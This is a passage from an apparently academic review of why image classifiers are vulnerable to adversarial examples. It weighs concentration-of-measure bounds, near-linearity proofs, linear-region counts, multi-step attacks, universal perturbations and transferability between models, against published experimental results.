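For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3% for every n. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by 0.018, and one spread over 150,528 values changes each by 0.0026. The change per value is again proportional to 1/√n.

Real image classes are far from evenly spread. If a class uses only half the range of each pixel, its density U is at least 2ⁿ, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 0.47√n, a change of 0.47 per pixel at every image size. The guarantee then moves from one scaling case to the other without any change in the classifier. The theorem also counts every change of predicted class as adversarial, even if the perturbation is large enough to change the correct answer.

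Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how confined real classes are by enclosing the images of each class in the smallest box aligned with their main directions of variation. For the vegetable seeds, the average box had a volume of about exp(−0.80n) at 32 × 32 pixels and exp(−2.91n) at 96 × 96. At the densities these volumes imply, the theorem guarantees nothing for perturbations below roughly 0.5 per pixel at the smaller size and 0.96 at the larger. Most of the networks failed at changes of about 0.01 or less. The boxes may be too small, because the researchers produced the 30,000 images per class by altering 300 originals, but the gap is roughly fiftyfold or more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

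*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) avoids assumptions about how images are distributed by applying the argument to noisy copies of a single photograph. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong, then at least half of the copies are within 2.33σ of an error. For σ = 0.1 and an image with 3,072 values, that distance is 0.23, while the noise has a length of about 5.5. This bound holds for every classifier, linear or not, and again explains why adversarial perturbations can be much smaller than random ones. It does not explain why the classifier makes errors in noise. A 2025 paper, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, applies a related geometric argument to convolutional networks with random weights.

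### Separating pixel count, intrinsic dimension and margin

An image's ambient dimension is its number of pixel values, and the intrinsic dimension of a class is the number of independent ways its images vary. Shafahi and colleagues compared handwritten digits enlarged to 56 × 56, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both data sets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so ambient dimension cannot explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues attribute it to the greater complexity of the photographs. But digits are also drawn in strong contrast, so their classes may be further apart.

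Intrinsic dimension does not obviously explain why networks are easier to fool at higher resolution, either. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that one class of photographs has an intrinsic dimension of about 20 in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although the ImageNet images have 49 times as many values.

An experiment that separates the possible causes would need artificial images in which each can change while the others stay fixed:

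| What changes | How to change it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel count | Copy every pixel into a larger block | Intrinsic dimension, difference between the classes per pixel |
| Intrinsic dimension | Add independent patterns that say nothing about the class | Pixel count, difference between the classes |
| Margin | Move the class averages closer together or further apart | Pixel count, intrinsic dimension |

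For each combination, the researchers would measure the smallest successful change per pixel and compare it with the best any classifier could achieve, which they could calculate because they designed the data. They would also have to train each network twice, once from the usual random weights and once from weights with no component in directions where the images never vary. Otherwise, an effect of the starting weights could be mistaken for an effect of dimension. The enlarged digits and photographs already fill most of the pixel-count row, and in those cases the outcome depended on how the classifier was trained.

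Another variable is the number of directions the attacker can use. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) keeps each image at 150,528 values and restricts the perturbation to a subspace of a chosen size. Adding this restriction to the experiment would help distinguish a network that is fragile in a few directions from one that is fragile in almost all of them.

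## Are deep networks close enough to linear over the distance an attack moves?

The linear explanation only requires the input gradient to stay roughly the same between an image and its nearest adversarial example, so a deep network can be nonlinear elsewhere. A short calculation shows how much the gradient can change over that distance before the explanation fails.

Let h be the gap between the current class's score and the target's, and let g be the gradient of h at the image. If the network were exactly linear, the boundary between the two classes would be at an L2 distance of D = h/‖g‖. Suppose instead that the gradient changes along the way, but never by more than a fraction ρ of its original length:

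‖∇h(x + v) − g‖ ≤ ρ‖g‖

A straight step in the direction −g then closes the gap at a rate of at least (1 − ρ)‖g‖, and no other path can close it faster than (1 + ρ)‖g‖. This puts limits on the distance to the boundary:

| Change in the gradient, ρ | Boundary is no closer than | One straight step reaches it within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | D |
| 1/3 | 0.75 D | 1.5 D |
| 1/2 | 0.67 D | 2 D |
| 1 | 0.5 D | No guarantee |

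A network whose gradient changes by a third is not linear, but a single gradient step still fools it within 1.5 times the distance the linear formula predicts.

### Proofs for networks with random weights

Mathematicians have bounded the change in the gradient for networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. The networks in these proofs have a single output, whose sign decides between two classes.

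Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for most random weights, an attacker who starts at an image x with d values and follows the gradient continuously will reverse the output's sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor. They showed that the gradient stays large along the path, but did not show that its direction stays the same. The attack therefore resembles PGD with tiny steps more than the fast gradient sign method.

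Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) replaced the path with one straight step in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. They considered only networks with one hidden layer, but that layer no longer had to be narrow. With ReLUs, the number of hidden units must be somewhat larger than the input dimension, but not exponential in it.

Bubeck and colleagues also distinguished three scales of distance for an image of length √d. Over macroscopic distances, comparable to √d, the network's output can be very complicated. Over much shorter, mesoscopic distances, its gradient is almost constant. ReLU networks also have a microscopic scale, at which the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The adversarial perturbation has a length of about 1, which is mesoscopic. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as confirming Goodfellow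 and colleagues' hypothesis.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. They also proved that the result can't hold for unlimited depth, because some very deep random ReLU networks compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. The theorem describes a mathematical limit, and no real network comes close to meeting its width condition. Even with one hidden layer, the proof requires the narrowest layer to be wider than the 240th power of the logarithm of the widest. For layers of 1,000 units, that power has about 200 digits, if an unspecified constant in the condition equals 1.

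In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) remove the upper limit on width and allow almost any activation function. They prove near-linearity only along the gradient, which is all that a one-step attack needs. They also argue that these theorems help explain why such a simple attack finds errors, whereas concentration of measure can explain only why errors lie close to most inputs.

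Image classifiers are often convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* proved that adversarial examples exist for such networks, but at a greater distance than necessary and without a method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to the order of ‖x‖/√d and proved that a single gradient step is enough to find one. Their proof requires a constant number of layers, a number of channels that doesn't grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU but allows smoothed versions of it. They conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU.

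For an image with 3,072 values, ‖x‖/√d is 1/55 of the image's length, and for one with 150,528 values it is 1/388. Daniely and Mehalel point out that this distance is essentially the shortest possible, since even a linear classifier with random weights requires a perturbation of that order.

### Three inequalities

The proof for convolutional networks combines three statements, each of which holds with high probability for random weights. Here a and C are positive constants that depend on the network's design but not on the size of the image:

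1. The size of the score at the image is at most a.
2. The length of the gradient at the image is at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The second and third statements imply that the gradient is at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 long everywhere within that distance. Suppose the score is positive. An attacker who follows the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the score by at least

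(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

The score started at a or less, so it is now negative and the predicted class has changed. For example, if a and C are both 1, the attacker moves a distance of 2 and the score falls from at most 1 to at most −1/3. A straight step of the same length changes the class too, because the gradient's component along the original direction also stays at least 2C/3.

The third statement concerns near-linearity. Daniely and Mehalel bound the change in the gradient by a product of three factors. Two stay constant as the image grows. The other depends on the largest entries of the gradient, and it shrinks towards zero because a random network spreads its gradient over many positions. As part of the proof, they split the input into spatial frequencies, which a convolution treats separately, to show that a random convolution stretches its input by at most a constant factor.

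The first statement is the hardest to apply to a trained classifier. A random network's score is unrelated to what the image shows, so nothing keeps it away from zero. Training pushes the correct class's score above the others. If training made the score ten times as large and left the gradient at the image unchanged, the attacker would have to move ten times as far, and the linear explanation would hold only if the gradient stayed nearly constant over that longer distance.

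### What is proved for trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. Two groups have since proved that training can produce fragile networks, though their theorems concern vulnerability, not how much the gradient changes. Montanari and Wu report that Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained until they classify every training example correctly. These networks are provably easy to fool if the number of training examples is at most √d, where d is the number of input values, or 55 images when each image has 3,072 values. Frei and colleagues likewise found that gradient-based training of ReLU networks favours solutions that are easy to fool.

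Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, proved near-linearity itself for some trained networks, but only in some directions. As in Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi's 2023 theorem, the training images lie in a flat subspace, here with ℓ of the d input dimensions, and training never changes the weights at right angles to it. The argument for random networks therefore still applies in those directions. If an attacker moves an image a distance R off the subspace, the off-subspace part of the gradient changes by at most

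20LR (√(log(m/δ)/(d − ℓ)) + log(1/δ)/m)

where m is the number of hidden units, L limits how quickly the activation function's slope can change, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

This bound is informative only in very high dimensions. For 784-pixel images that occupy 32 dimensions, with 1,000 hidden units, L = R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the gradient may change by up to 2.6. If the activation function's slope never exceeds 1, the minimum gradient length that the theorem guarantees is less than 1, so the gradient could change completely. With 150,528 dimensions and the other numbers unchanged, the bound falls to 0.27. The theorem also doesn't cover directions in which the training images vary, and it requires an activation function whose slope never reaches zero, which again excludes ReLU.

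In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, with the images scaled so that ‖x‖/√d equals 1. For most of the 1,000 digits tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units, which is of the same order as in random networks. But gradient descent takes many steps, so the result doesn't show that the gradient stays constant along the way.

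### Counting linear regions

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one linear region of a ReLU network to the next. It follows the line through the network layer by layer and records where the input to a unit crosses zero.

Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear regions crossed by lines from test images to the versions produced by the fast gradient sign method. These lines crossed many regions, usually more than lines of the same length in random directions. For ordinarily trained networks on one of their data sets, the median ratio of the two counts was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. They concluded that they had falsified the "fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation, which they understood to be that an image and its adversarial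 version lie in the same linear region.

Goodfellow and colleagues needed only near-linearity, and a gradient can stay almost constant across many linear regions. In a network with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, half of them active and all with weights of about the same size, each unit that switches on or off adds a small vector to the gradient or removes one. These vectors point in unrelated directions, so if a fraction p of the units switches, the gradient changes by only about √(2p) of its length.

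With 3,072 inputs, a random perturbation 1/55 as long as the image switches about 0.57% of the units. In a hidden layer of 10,000 units, the line crosses about 57 region boundaries and the gradient changes by about 11%. With 100,000 units, the line crosses about 570, but the gradient still changes by about 11%. A raw count of regions therefore depends heavily on how many units the network has and is a poor measure of how much its output bends. The ratio of 1.36 is a fairer comparison because both lines pass through the same network, but in this random network it would correspond to a gradient change only 17% larger.

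Because the assumption they had tested was stronger than necessary, Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region along the line, giving more weight to regions that covered more of the line. The average error was over 250%, which is much stronger evidence against near-linearity than the region counts.

If that error is relative to the length of the original gradient, rotation alone cannot account for it, because a gradient that reversed direction without changing length would differ from the original by only 200%. The gradients along the line must then have been, on average, at least 1.5 times as long as those at the images. If the slope grows away from the image, the boundary can be closer than the linear formula predicts, and the nonlinearity then makes the network easier to fool. However, a few images where the gradient is almost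 zero can dominate an average, and Sotoudeh and Thakur give no median.

Paiton and colleagues found fifty short perturbations at right angles to each other, which also implies that the gradient changes direction substantially near CIFAR-10 images. These two results are hard to reconcile with a gradient that stays almost constant whichever way the input moves. They are compatible with near-linearity along the gradient, a weaker property that Montanari and Wu proved for random networks.

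### One step against many

Projected gradient descent can change direction after every step, and a simplified network shows what difference this makes. Suppose that changing each pixel contributes separately to closing the score gap, and that no pixel may change by more than ε. In a linear network, each contribution grows steadily until the pixel has changed by ε. Suppose instead that some pixels' contributions peak at a change of ε/2 and fall back to zero at ε.

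The one-step attack uses only the slope at the original image, so it moves pixels whose slope reverses at ε/2 all the way to ε and gains nothing from them. An attack with many small steps recomputes the slope at each step, so it keeps these pixels close to ε/2 and gets half of what a linear pixel would have contributed. If one pixel in five behaves this way, the one-step attack achieves 80% of the linear gain and the multi-step attack 90%. If all pixels do, the figures are 0% and 50%.

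The advantage of multi-step attacks therefore shows that the gradient changes within the attack's range, but the difference in error rates is a poor measure of how much it changes. In the example with one pixel in five, the multi-step attack is only an eighth stronger, but that could produce a large difference in error rates if many images have margins between the two attacks' gains. Some of the advantage may also come from the softmax loss, whose gradient can change direction even when every score is linear.

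The first step of an attack often causes most of the errors in an ordinarily trained network. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack made their maxout network misclassify about nine digits in ten, so more steps could have added few errors. Durgule recorded when a small convolutional network first misclassified pictures of clothing during a 20-step attack with ε = 0.1. The ordinarily trained network mostly failed right after the first step, which changed each pixel by up to 0.025 from a random starting point within the ε limit. With three random starts per picture, the full attack fooled the network on all 10,000 test pictures.

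The two attacks differ far more on networks trained against one-step attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues measured the benefit of adversarial training with the same one-step attack they had used in training. According to Bubeck and colleagues, Madry and colleagues later showed that such networks remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks, and that training against multi-step attacks protects them better.

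In catastrophic overfitting, a network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks during training against one-step attacks, though it still resists the one-step ones. The simplified network shows how this can happen. One-step training measures the loss only at the end of the step, where every pixel has changed by ε. The network can keep the loss low there by becoming harder to fool throughout the permitted range, or by becoming nonlinear, so that the loss rises and falls again before the end of the step. In the second case, an attacker can fool the network by stopping halfway, even though the training loss is low.

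Catastrophic overfitting shows that training can create strong curvature over the distance an attack moves. How linear a network is at this scale therefore depends on its training as well as its architecture. This curvature can also make a network resist the fast gradient sign method without being robust. To reduce the curvature, some defences train with a penalty on changes in the gradient.

### Choosing a target by its linear distance

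If networks are nearly linear over the distance of an attack, the gradients at the original image should indicate which wrong class is easiest to reach. In a linear classifier, the nearest boundary belongs to the class with the smallest ratio of score gap to the size of the gradient difference. AutoAttack, the usual test for robust networks, instead aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

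Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir's attack, MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting), computes this ratio once, at the original image, for the 100 highest-scoring classes. It then runs a 100-step gradient attack targeting each of the nine classes with the smallest ratios. In two ImageNet examples where AutoAttack had failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

Across nine robust networks, MALT fooled every image that AutoAttack fooled and usually a few more. It reduced the most robust ImageNet network's accuracy under attack to 59.84%, compared with 59.90% for AutoAttack, and was about five times as fast. The speed is weak evidence of linearity, because it comes mainly from leaving out most of AutoAttack's other attacks. One of those uses no gradients and accounts for 5,000 of AutoAttack's 9,727 passes through the network. A fairer test keeps the attack the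 same and changes only the choice of targets. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir report that the same network's accuracy under attack was 59.94% when the targets were the nine highest-scoring classes. Choosing targets by the linear ranking instead therefore lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

Successful attacks were more concentrated at the top of MALT's ranking than at the top of the ranking by score, so the gradients at the original image do contain useful information about distant boundaries. But a ranking can be useful even when the estimated distances are far off, especially when the attacker tries nine classes and takes a hundred corrective steps towards each.

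Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir also measured the relative change in the gradient. They moved each test image in 100 small steps, up to 8/255 per pixel for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. The gradient hardly changed in random directions, but in its own direction the changes accumulated and became larger. For a few examples, they compared the scores on the way to an adversarial example with the straight lines predicted from the original gradients. The two were similar, although the curves were less linear for an image on which AutoAttack failed.

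The average change in the gradient was nearly the same for both data sets, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many values. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir take this as evidence for near-linearity, which by their definition should not weaken as the dimension grows. However, the ImageNet perturbations were half as large per pixel and the two networks have different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

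A more serious limitation is that all these networks were trained to resist attacks. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions along a line in networks trained this way than in ordinary ones. Near-linearity in robust networks therefore does not show that ordinary networks, which the linear explanation was meant to cover, are nearly linear too.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

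Recent studies with other aims have found that linear approximations work over short distances and then break down. *Semantic Router* (2025) tested how well a linear approximation predicts the image features inside models that process both pictures and text. For one model, the relative error was at most 3% for small steps and grew with larger ones. The steps started from an adversarial perturbation and added increasing amounts of an ordinary image, so they did not follow the path from an image to its adversarial example.

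Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, trained networks against attacks using a linear approximation built from the network's weights and the pattern of active units, without computing input gradients. On handwritten digits, their networks matched those trained with three-step PGD for perturbations up to 2% of the image's length, and those trained with 40-step PGD up to 1.2%. They did worse on larger perturbations. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues fooled their digit classifiers with perturbations at least 6% of the image's length. Together, these results suggest the approximation fails well before the distance of a typical attack on digits, but the evidence is indirect because Johnson and Rim measured the robustness that results from training, not the error of the approximation.

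Durgule measured the cosine between gradients at successive PGD steps in his clothing classifier, which is 1 if the direction doesn't change. At the first step, it averaged 0.76 (a turn of about 41 degrees) in the network adversarially trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.20 (about 79 degrees) in the one trained with ε = 0.2. The ordinary network's gradients were moderately aligned at first and became less so. A quarter of the permitted perturbation was thus enough to turn the gradient substantially. Durgule tested only one small architecture, and he measured the gradient of the loss, not of the scores.

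### A measurement that would settle the question

Counting linear regions cannot settle whether a network is close enough to linear over the distance an attack moves, and networks with smooth activation functions have no such regions to count. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) defines nonlinearity as the mean squared difference between the change in the correct class's score along the fast gradient sign direction and a straight line. This measure is more relevant, but the line runs from the starting point to a later point on the same curve, so the measure doesn't show whether one could have predicted where the curve ends up from the gradient at the image.

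A direct test would use the shortest successful perturbation and ask how much of its effect the original gradient explains. For each image that a network classifies correctly, researchers would:

1. find the shortest perturbation r that changes the answer, with a strong multi-step attack;
2. compute the gap h between the score of the original class and that of the new one at the original image, and the gradient g of that gap;
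3. divide the predicted reduction in the gap, −g·r, by the actual reduction, which is h because the gap is zero at the boundary;
4. compare the length of r with the linear prediction h/‖g‖ and with the shortest single gradient step that succeeds;
5. record the relative change in g at several points between x and x + r.

Measuring the score gap instead of the loss avoids the nonlinearity that softmax adds. Researchers would need to report medians and ranges, since a few images with tiny gradients can distort an average. They would also need to test current network designs, with both ordinary and adversarial training, at full ImageNet resolution.

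If the ratio in the third step is close to 1 for most images and the three lengths in the fourth step are similar, ordinary networks are linear enough for the explanation to work. If r is much longer than h/‖g‖, the slope flattens out, making the network more robust than the linear formula predicts. If r is much shorter, the original gradient accounts for only part of the reduction. Most of the vulnerability would then come from slopes that appear only away from the original image, and curvature would explain it better than linearity.

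## Do perturbations act as class templates across images and models?

In a linear classifier, adding the target class's weights to an image and subtracting the current class's weights narrows the gap between the two scores by the same amount on every image. If deep networks behave the same way, one perturbation should fool a network on many images. If networks trained for the same task learn similar templates, that perturbation should also fool other networks and push them towards the same wrong class.

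### Agreement on the wrong class

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another because many perturbations have a positive dot product with both models' loss gradients, which is enough to raise the loss of a nearly linear model. This does not explain why the two models pick the same wrong class, so they also hypothesized that networks resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data.

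To test it, they made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and took the ones it misclassified. They gave these to softmax regression, which is linear, and to a shallow RBF network, which is not. The last column here follows from dividing the first percentage by the second:

| Second model | Same wrong class, among all the maxout network's mistakes | Same wrong class, where both models erred | Second model also erred |
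|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% | about 65% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% | about 29% |

Counting only the digits that both models got wrong is fairer, because a model that classifies a digit correctly cannot match the maxout network's wrong answer. Most of the difference between 54.6% and 16.0% comes from the RBF network making fewer mistakes on these digits.

The fairer comparison still lacks a baseline. A distorted 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, so any two reasonable models should agree far more often than the 11% expected from unrelated models whose mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. The RBF network also matched softmax regression on 53.6% of their shared mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that even the RBF network has a strong linear component, but natural confusions between digits could produce the same figure.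 Comparing the models' mistakes on unaltered digits would show how much of the agreement is due to the perturbation.

The hypothesis is also hard to extend to photographs. Karpathy's best linear classifier for ImageNet classified 3% of images correctly, so a network that gets most photographs right must give different answers for most of them.

### One perturbation for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that changes a network's answer on most photographs. Their algorithm builds v gradually:

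1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training photographs.
2. Take the next photograph x. If adding v already changes the network's answer, move on.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that takes x + v to a decision boundary, and add it to v.
4. If v is now too large, replace it with the closest perturbation within the size limit.
5. Keep going through the photographs until v changes the answer on a large enough share of them.

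They computed each perturbation from 10,000 photographs and let it change each pixel value by at most 10 brightness steps out of 255, which is hard to see. On 50,000 new photographs, the perturbations changed the answers of six ImageNet networks 77.8% to 93.7% of the time, depending on the network. Even a perturbation computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's answer on more than 30% of new ones.

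This confirms the prediction that one perturbation can work on many images. But the networks' local templates vary from photograph to photograph. On the network CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an L2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average photograph, changed 85% of the answers. A random perturbation of that length changed 10%. The smallest perturbation for one photograph, scaled up to the same length, changed far fewer answers than the universal one. Judging from the figures Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give, such a perturbation typically has an original length of about 50, so they had scaled it up about forty times. In a linear classifier whose templates are equally long and at right angles, a perturbation scaled up that much should fool the classifier on nearly every photograph.

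The templates are also related to each other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated that if the boundaries near different photographs had unrelated orientations, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a successful random one, roughly 20,000. They found that the smallest perturbations for many photographs mostly had directions close to a subspace with relatively few dimensions. A random vector of length 2,000 drawn from the 100 main directions changed the classifier's answer on 38% of new photographs.

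For a two-class linear classifier, all these directions would be parallel. But with 1,000 classes, the differences between templates can span 999 dimensions, so finding 100 important directions is compatible with a linear explanation. A universal perturbation is then one useful mixture of directions among many. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the order of the photographs, the algorithm produced nearly perpendicular perturbations, with cosines of at most 0.1. After they trained a network further on images altered by ten universal perturbations, a newly computed one still changed 76.2% of its answers, down from 93.7%.

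The resulting labels fit the template explanation better. The algorithm has no target class, yet GoogLeNet assigned most of the altered photographs to a few dominant labels. Adding a template would have this effect, because on every image it would raise the score of the class whose weights align best with it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest a different but compatible explanation, that the dominant labels occupy large regions of image space.

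### Does the photograph act as noise?

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, tested more directly whether a universal perturbation behaves like a pattern laid over the photograph. They gave the network VGG19 a photograph, a perturbation and the sum of the two as separate inputs, and recorded the scores of all 1,000 classes for each. They then computed how strongly the scores for the sum correlated with those for the photograph alone and for the perturbation alone.

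When ordinary random noise is added to a photograph, the photograph still largely determines the network's scores. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, left a correlation of 0.91 between the scores for the photograph alone and those for the sum. When the noise was replaced with a universal perturbation designed to make the network classify images as "sea lion", the scores for the sum followed those for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the photograph's scores was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the perturbation contains the dominant features and the photograph acts like noise.

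They used this idea to build targeted perturbations without the original training images. The perturbations contained faint patterns resembling sea lions. Photographs from unrelated collections worked almost as well as ImageNet photographs, as one would expect if they serve only as a background. White images and pure noise worked less well, so the background's content matters to some extent.

In a linear classifier, the scores add up exactly:

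f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) − b

where f(x) is the list of scores for the photograph, f(r) the list for the perturbation alone, and b the list of biases. The high correlation between f(r) and f(x + r) fits this formula. It even goes beyond what the linear explanation needs, because a perturbation shown alone is far from any photograph and near-linearity is only supposed to hold over short distances.

But the correlations do not show that the scores add. If the scores do add, the photograph's contribution remains in full, and the perturbation's larger contribution hides it. If the network is nonlinear, the perturbation might suppress the photograph's contribution altogether. Subtracting f(r) from f(x + r) would distinguish these cases, because the remainder should match the photograph's scores, f(x), only if the scores add.

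When two ordinary photographs are added together, the network's scores for the combined image are only roughly the sum of its scores for each photograph. If the scores added exactly and the two photographs' scores were uncorrelated, the squared correlations between the combined image's scores and each photograph's scores would sum to 1. The averages and spreads that Zhang and colleagues report for 1,000 pairs imply a sum of about 0.7 when the network gave the combined image the same label as one of the photographs, and about 0.6 otherwise. But adding a whole photograph changes an image much more than an adversarial perturbation does, so this is little evidence about whether scores add for small changes.

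By contrast, the scores for perturbations made for a single image correlated only weakly with the scores for the perturbed image. The perturbed image's scores still resembled those of the original photograph, even though the predicted class had changed. Zhang and colleagues infer that such a perturbation forms the target's features only in combination with its image. Their measure may exaggerate the contrast because it gives all 1,000 scores equal weight. Raising the sea lion score alone would change the predicted class but leave the other 999 scores unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues also found in their relabelling experiment that image-specific perturbations carry information about the target class.

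A universal perturbation is therefore fairly close to a superimposed template, partly because the search for it filters out anything that depends on a particular image. The evidence that ordinary adversarial perturbations act as templates is much weaker.

### The same perturbation on another network

Universal perturbations also work across architectures. The one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-19 changed the answers of five other networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of photographs. Perturbations computed for GoogLeNet changed the other networks' answers less often, on 39.2% to 46.2% of photographs.

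A change of answer is a weak test of shared templates, since a perturbation can succeed by disrupting whatever the second network relies on. If the networks shared a sea lion template, the second network should also answer "sea lion". Zhang and colleagues tested their VGG19 perturbation on other networks:

| Network tested | Photographs misclassified | Photographs classified as "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|
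| VGG19 itself | 92.5% | 75.6% |
| VGG16 | 83.4% | 44.5% |
| AlexNet | 53.7% | 0.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 0.02% |
| ResNet152 | 35.4% | 0.01% |

By their definition, the middle column includes photographs that a network would have misclassified anyway, so the last column is more informative. It shows that the target class often carries over between VGG16 and VGG19, which have almost the same design. Between unrelated designs it practically never does, which contradicts the simplest version of the shared-template idea. The high agreement on handwritten digits therefore does not extend to these networks and 1,000 classes.

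### How many directions do two models share?

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017) counted the directions in which a perturbation fools two models at once. They looked for perturbations at right angles to each other that each have a large enough component along the gradient. For an exactly linear two-class classifier whose boundary is at distance D, an attacker who may use perturbations up to length L can find at most (L/D)² of them. If D is 1 and L is 5, the maximum is 25.

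This formula explains how one template can allow many successful directions, so finding many with Tramèr and colleagues' method is not evidence of curvature. The fifty directions that Paiton and colleagues found are evidence of curvature because their search started from the shortest perturbation.

On MNIST, with an L2 limit of 5 (a typical change of about 0.18 per pixel), they compared pairs of networks:

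| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the source network, on average | 44.3 | 15.2 |
| Directions that also fool the second network | 24.9 | 2.2 |
| Success of random mixtures on the source network | 99% | 80% |
| Success of random mixtures on the second network | 89% | 63% |

The fully connected networks share more than half of the directions, while the convolutional ones share about a seventh. Networks that process images in a more structured way may rely less on common templates, but this comparison covers only two pairs.

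Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the boundaries of different models are. Along the gradient direction, the boundary of a fully connected network was an average of 1.64 from the test digits, and the average gap between it and the boundary of a similar network was 0.32. An attacker who goes about 20% further than needed to fool one network will therefore often fool both. This helps explain why the perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues transferred much better when enlarged. The boundaries of different kinds of model were also close together in random directions and in the direction of real digits from other classes, so the similarity is not specific to adversarial directions. Adversarial training with a one-step attack widened the average gap only from 0.32 to 0.63.

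### A perturbation made without any model

The most literal test of the template picture uses no network at all. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, which is the template of the nearest-centroid classifier, and added it to or subtracted it from test digits with an L2 length of 4. Some of the altered digits show a faint ghost of the other digit, but a person can still read them easily. Accuracy fell in every model:

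| Model | Ordinary digits | Digits shifted by the difference between class averages |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They prove that such a perturbation fools a model some of the time if two conditions hold. First, the last layer's weights must point roughly along the difference between the class averages in the network's internal representation. Second, the earlier layers must turn a shift between the class averages in pixel space into a similar shift in that representation. The first three models met both conditions. The convolutional network failed the second but still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits.

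The method also worked on malware detection. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of each app's 1,000 yes-or-no properties reduced a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%. Two models can therefore share a perturbation simply because both respond to the difference between the class averages.

Tramèr and colleagues then constructed a case in which transfer fails. They altered two central pixels in every digit, allowing negative values, so that the two pixels have opposite signs in images of 3s and the same sign in images of 7s. The product of the two pixels therefore predicts the class perfectly. A quadratic model learned to rely on this product, which a linear model cannot compute.

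Small perturbations still fooled both models, but ordinary gradient perturbations fooled only the linear model, and flipping the signs of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic one. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between the two. Two models can therefore be accurate and fragile without sharing any adversarial perturbations, if they have learned different patterns.

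### Shared weights or shared features?

Ilyas and colleagues offer the main alternative to the 2014 hypothesis. They argue that perturbations transfer because models trained on similar data learn the same fragile but predictive patterns. For a linear classifier the two accounts agree, since a pattern it has learned is part of its weights. They differ for quadratic models trained on the altered digits. The fragile pattern these models learn has no fixed template, because how to reverse the sign of a product of two pixels depends on the pixels' signs in that image. Two such models should still fool each other because they have learned the same pattern, and resemblance to a common linear classifier could not explain that transfer.

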